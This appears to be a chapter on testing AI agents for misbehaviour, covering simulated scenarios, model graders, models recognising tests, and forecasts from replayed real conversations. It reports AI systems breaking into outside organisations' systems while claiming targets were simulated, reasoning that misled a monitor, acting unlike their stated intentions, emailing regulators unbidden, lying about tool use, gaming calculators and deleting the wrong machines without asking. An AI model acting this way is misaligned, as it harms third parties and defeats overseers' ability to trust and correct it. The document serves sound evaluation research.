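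The same thing could easily happen with the file agent. A simulated employee would probably name the right folder and answer the agent's questions, while a real one might do neither. Tests with simulated employees could still show whether the agent obeys a clear but improper order. They are a poor way to measure how often it deletes the wrong thing because it misunderstood someone.

### Grades that are wrong

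A realistic test is useful only if it is graded correctly. Petrova and Burden used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade all their tests from 1 to 5, and had 50 people grade a sample of 50 transcripts. The model's grade was within one point of the people's average for 84% of the sample. When they reduced the grades to pass, borderline or fail, the model's grades matched the people's for 70% of the transcripts. They had deliberately included many borderline transcripts, so agreement on an ordinary sample might well be higher.

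People agreed closely about clear failures but much less about borderline cases, where their grades typically differed from the average by about a point. The same pattern appeared in the kidney studies. A model judge can't reliably match people's verdicts on cases where people disagree.

The model's reasons for its grades also differed from the people's. Both marked which good and bad behaviours they had seen. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.69 for the good behaviours and only 0.11 for the bad ones. The disagreement may not matter much if a developer only wants to know which of the tested models did better, but it matters a lot if the developer uses the judge's explanation to decide what to fix.

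Human reviewers are hardest to replace when an accusation is serious and rarely true. Souly and colleagues had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they could sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged a small number of transcripts as sabotage. People reviewed some of these and found only false alarms. Usually, the model's work was less than ideal, but it had given a reasonable explanation.

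That is roughly what we should expect. Suppose sabotage occurs in one transcript in 10,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it catches every real case, about 99 flags in 100 will be false. A person can read the flagged transcripts because there are so few, but that won't find sabotage the grader missed.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Williams and colleagues found signs of it far more often in traditional alignment tests than in real use. Even if people rate a scenario as realistic, a model may notice clues that they missed.

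Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a tool that returns an oddly convenient result, from suspicion caused by the task, which may look like a test however well the tester simulates everything around it. To isolate the environment, they took records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, had a model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks in their simulator. Models then read one real and one simulated transcript and said which came from a test.

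The best model could tell the simulated environment from a real one 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing for ordinary work. But the models could still identify the sabotage tests, often because the stakes were so high.

This may be unavoidable, because the audit would look like a test even on a perfect copy of the finance drive. But a real order to delete the evidence would look like a test too, so an agent that suspects a test in the simulation might also suspect one outside it. In that case, its behaviour in the simulation could still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use.

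Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make tests harder to recognise. In one method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message or tool result, and a copy of the model under test criticises the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. To measure the result, a copy of the model compares a test transcript with a real one. The "realism win rate" is how often it picks the test as more realistic, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

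| Model under test | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate after criticism and redrafting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The second method runs the agent inside the software it would use in practice, such as Claude Code, so its instructions and tools are real. In tests of coding agents, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but no other model's win rate rose above 3%.

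In these comparisons, the model could have recognised a test by its subject. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore re-created 50 real coding tasks. They started each simulation with the user's actual first message and compared the result with the original session. Redrafting helped all four models, but even with the more effective method, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the original more than 80% of the time. This is much less encouraging than the AISI result. Newer models are probably better at spotting simulations, but the two studies also used different simulators and asked the models different questions.

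The win rate probably overstates the problem, since a model looking for a fake may notice things it would overlook while working. Counting only the models that mention a test would understate the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A tester can avoid some of the problem by starting from a real session and inventing only what happens next, as in a local query. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures how much realism is lost this way. A judge model compares both the original session and its invented continuation with other real sessions, and the loss is the difference between the two win rates. A third of the real sessions contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't treat misbehaviour as the sign of a test.

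### What realistic tests find

Greater realism also changed which failures the tests found. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' ordinary tests, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was mostly drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it found documents proving wrongdoing, got a blunt order to drop the matter and had nobody else to tell. The redrafted tests never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the redrafted tests. It had refused openly harmful requests, but often went along with harm hidden in routine work.

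Both results would be useful to the company with the file agent. The audit resembles the situation that led GPT-5.5 to take drastic action, and the company would want to know about that even if such situations are rare. But agents probably encounter improper requests more often as routine work, so tests that cover only dramatic cases could miss the more likely failure.

As the auditor redrafted its messages to make them more realistic, however, the tests drifted away from the behaviour they were supposed to examine, especially when GPT-5.5 was the critic. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer tests with more attempts, they provoked worse behaviour, but the transcripts looked less real. A developer who wants to find the worst an agent can do might prefer the longer tests, while one who wants to know how it will normally behave should prefer the realistic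 ones.

Redrafting also lets the model under test help write its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model took advantage of this, but they didn't investigate it. A company that used the method on the file agent should at least have a person check that each case still had its difficult part after redrafting.

### When the surroundings are real

In 2026, some models made the opposite mistake and treated real surroundings as a test. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

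Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated, because they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. After a closer look, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. When separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, saw the same evidence without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic acknowledged relying too heavily on the models' own account.

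The reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Overseers might do better if they judged an agent's actions before reading its stated reasons, though nobody has tested this on people here. People also had to judge how serious each incident was. Anthropic's researchers rated the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying of the three they studied in depth, and described their ratings as subjective.

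Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at UK AISI in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI researchers then replayed the most serious run in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). They stopped the model just before it acted and added evidence to its notes that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said, given enough of this evidence, that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when they let it continue the task, it went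 ahead in every sample. Several other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

The people who read about the electric shocks also predicted poorly what people with real money at stake would do. Similarly, interviewing an AI agent can't replace a test in which it acts. If the file agent says it would never destroy evidence, the company has learned how it answers that question but still doesn't know what it would do.

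Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Mythos 5 justified harmful actions on the grounds that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. So a developer can't assume that tests always make a model look better than it is.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that excuses harm this way may make the same excuse when the situation is real.

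### Finding the right situation to invent

The incidents support the case for red-teaming, but they also show that it can miss a severe failure when nobody has thought of the right situation to test. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and none of them had combined an exercise with no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. The failure was easy to find when Anthropic later built simulated exercises of this kind. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

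Those percentages don't predict how often the model will misbehave in real use, because the auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. The test can still show whether a new version does better than the last one under the same conditions, without anyone waiting for another break-in.

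When the company tests the lone contract on a copy of its drive, it could put the file agent under similar pressure by asking for more space than the agent can free without deleting something it should keep. The log wouldn't contain such a case until an employee had asked for too much space and the agent had provided it.

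## Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

Putting the file agent under pressure could show that it will delete a lone contract, but not how many contracts the company should expect to lose next year. To estimate that, the company could take last month's real requests and see what the new version of the agent would do with them. OpenAI has tried this with ChatGPT and calls the method deployment simulation.

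### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues begin with a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The new model, which OpenAI hasn't yet released, then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A model called GPT-5 Thinking also checks each reply for 20 known kinds, from sexual content to lying about tools. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies it flags. If OpenAI releases the new model, the researchers run the same checks on its real replies and compare the results with the forecasts.

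Each case is therefore partly encountered and partly invented. A person really wrote the message, but the new reply never reached anyone.

Models graded all the replies, so the study doesn't test people's verdicts. Because the same grader judged replies from before and after release, the comparison shows only how well the method predicts what that grader will flag later. If the grader misses a certain kind of lie, it will miss that kind both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but a company copying the method should probably have overseers judge a random sample of replies from both stages.

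### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test made up of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Because both used prompts from real users, the comparison is evidence for choosing real prompts at random instead of picking difficult ones, but it doesn't show how either method would compare with using invented prompts.

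The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparable cases (92%) where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no violations from any of the models and so predicted no change. The simulation's lead was much narrower when smaller changes were included, with 20 of 27 cases right against 16 for the difficult prompts.

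OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold difference counts equally. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are nearly a hundred times as common as others, so repeating the previous model's rates would probably produce a high correlation too.

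The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). They were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it can't use the simulation only where it helps.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
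|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted a large rise in lying about tools. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a fall, but the rate tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low.

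To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its users' messages again. The model and the messages were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without those errors the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly good news, because OpenAI can fix its software more easily than it can guess what users will ask next.

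The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then revised them after the release but before looking at the results. They later found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with, both of which had made the simulation look better. Correcting one weakened the evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than the difficult prompts do (p rose from 0.006 to 0.047), and they no longer treat that result as confirmed.

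OpenAI has used the method for later releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety testing, says that changes to the simulation made it impossible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. To learn whether its forecasts work, a developer needs to keep a copy of the old measuring procedure and run it again after release.

### Whether the model suspects a test

Replaying real conversations should also make models less likely to suspect a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It labelled almost all the transcripts from traditional tests as tests. Many of these were easy to spot because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file called solution.py, so the model might recognise fewer tests if they were better disguised.

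Models also referred to being tested much less often in real use. Williams and colleagues found that in 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that its alignment was being tested, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar moments of real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct explanation moved its success rate in one direction, and a wrong explanation moved it in the other.

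So a model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. If the file agent thinks a test measures how much space it can free, it may delete the lone contract to get a good score. The test would then overstate the risk in ordinary work, where nobody is scoring the agent.

### When the reply depends on tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, because the conversation contains most of what the model needs. Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent may use tools hundreds of times in a single turn, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. A developer also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

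Williams and colleagues therefore had another model make up the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. At first, a judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

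Some evidence suggests that the resulting forecasts are useful. Simulations of employees' coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than its predecessor to take actions that users would strongly object to. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use. In one case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted work on three others without asking.

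Realism is still a problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original ones. Several models had produced the original runs, so part of this gap may come from Astra being more suspicious than they were. Leaving out tasks where either model voiced suspicion made little difference to Astra's advantage, but either could have suspected a test without mentioning it.

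The company with the file agent would have an easier job. It could restore a backup of its drive from the day of each request, and would only need to simulate things outside the drive, such as an employee's answer to a question.

Simulation can also be useful even when it isn't used to forecast behaviour. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with made-up tool results, running 100 simulated cases in under ten minutes. These tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before they reached customers. Nubank still bases its release decisions on results from real customers.

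### Public conversations

Outside researchers can't normally see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the WildChat forecasts were used to pick which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

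Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates of misbehaviour estimated from WildChat and the real rates. The estimates were much less accurate for agents. Errors for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the chats had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

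Sheahan and Carroll also compared a ranking based on WildChat with one based on Petri, the tool that invents high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings of 11 models were almost the same, agreeing on 53 of 55 pairs. Whether the cases are real or invented may therefore hardly matter for choosing the generally better-behaved model. But the researchers suspect that common faults, such as making up facts or agreeing to too much, may account for much of a model's overall Petri score. If so, the match is weak evidence about whether everyday chats can reveal the severe failures Petri was designed to find.

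### Real and synthetic messages in content moderation

Content moderation offers an older and more direct comparison of real and invented cases, in which people gave the verdicts. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a filter for OpenAI to detect hateful, sexual, violent and other undesired messages. They started with about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, then 60,000 real messages from users. At each stage, they tested the filter on other real messages and scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching more bad messages with fewer false alarms.

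| What the filter detects | Public examples only | With synthetic examples added | With real messages added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Synthetic examples helped most with the problems they were designed to fix. An early version of the filter had treated the phrase "black women." as hateful. The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. The contrast taught the filter that neither the insult nor the mention of a group was hateful by itself.

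Real messages helped more in every case except sexual content involving minors, even though they were added last, when extra examples usually help less. The test favoured them, though, because it also used real messages. The filter got worse when Markov and colleagues added twice as many generated examples as they had labelled ones and took each label from the instruction that had produced the text. A smaller set of generated examples, based on rare real ones and labelled by people, improved it. The generator was GPT-3, so a current model would probably write more realistic messages.

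The real messages were useful partly because the researchers didn't choose them all at random. Only about 0.04% of users' prompts involved self-harm, for example, so a random sample would have wasted most of the labellers' time. They combined random messages with ones the filter rated as probably bad and ones whose rating was uncertain. About 40% of this selection broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The selection also contained 22 times as many threats against particular groups as the random sample.

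### Correcting for unequal sampling

That selection doesn't show that 40% of users' messages broke the rules, because it was deliberately uneven. A sample like this can still give a fair estimate if the people who drew it know how likely each case was to be chosen.

Suppose a monitor scans 1,000,000 conversations and flags 10,000. Overseers review a random 10% of the flagged conversations and a random 0.1% of the others. Each flagged conversation they review represents 10, and each unflagged one represents 1,000.

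| | Conversations | Reviewed | Bad ones found | Each represents | Estimated bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 990 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,990 | 51 | | 1,500 |

The estimate is 1,500 bad conversations, or 0.15%. Among the conversations that overseers reviewed, 2.6% were bad, which is about 17 times too high.

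The weighted estimate is imprecise, though, because two-thirds of it comes from a single conversation. If the overseers had found no failures among the unflagged conversations, the estimate would have been 500, and if they had found two, it would have been 2,500. The company could make the estimate more precise by moving most of its reviewing to the unflagged conversations, but its overseers would then find far fewer failures to learn from.

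An invented case like the audit can't be weighted this way, because the weight is one divided by the chance of drawing the case from real use, and the audit wasn't drawn from real use. A local query can't take the weight of the entry it edits either. If the company drew the old drafts from its log with a chance of one in 1,000, that entry represents about 1,000 others, but the edited version with the lone contract doesn't represent 1,000 deletions of lone contracts. To find out how common those are, the company would have to search its log for deletions that included a file with no other copy.

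A related method can estimate how a model responds once somebody has chosen the case. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a model's replies to a fixed prompt would be harmful. It samples replies from a source that produces harmful ones more often, then weights them to correct for this. A reply that is 1,000 times as likely from that source as from the original model counts as a thousandth of a reply. The weights can be calculated because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it could write. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the same approach gave reliable estimates from 1,000 samples instead of 10,000.

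So the company might learn that the file agent would obey the finance director once in 1,000 attempts. The company would still need to know how often finance directors give such orders, which it can't learn from the agent's probabilities.

### Failures too rare to appear

Even a perfect simulation can only find failures that turn up in its sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a random sample of 1 million contains at least one is

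1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, the sample has to be about three divided by the failure rate. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that is about 30 million conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of those one-in-10-million failures every day.

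The developer's options depend on why the failure is rare. If the model very occasionally gives a terrible reply to an ordinary message, the developer can replay ordinary messages many times, or use the weighting method for replies. If the model nearly always fails in a situation that hardly ever arises, replaying conversations that don't include it won't help. The audit may well be a failure of this second kind. If it comes up about once every two years, the company would need nearly six years of logs for a 95% chance of having at least one example, whereas a language model could write one right away.

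OpenAI's latest tests show how much invented situations can add to replays of real tasks. When the company replayed its employees' coding tasks, it flagged severe misbehaviour by Astra in 0.063% of them. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by submitting malicious code to somebody else's project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Routine coding tasks would probably never have revealed these attacks. Astra often considered that the exercises might be simulated, so the rate in a real exercise could be quite different.

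OpenAI uses both approaches. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing.

### Requests that the records leave out

Old conversations also come from people who knew what the old system could do. Suppose the company now lets its file agent email documents to people outside the company. Last year's log contains no requests to do this, because the agent couldn't do it then. Replaying the whole log would give the new version a good record without testing its new ability.

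Changes in what users asked caused fairly small forecasting errors across the GPT-5 series, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the errors would stay small after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Misbehaviour rates for the same model often varied more from week to week than between releases, so they suggest using the most recent conversations. The company could go further by inventing email requests before the launch, then replacing them with real ones as employees start to use the feature.

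Privacy also leaves gaps in the data. OpenAI's main study used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts describe only the remaining conversations. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects they least want on record, including some where a bad reply could do the most harm.

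The file agent's log could have the same gap. The finance and legal departments may have good reasons to keep overseers out of their folders, and an order to destroy evidence is most likely to come up there. Overseers can judge an invented version of that order without reading confidential files.
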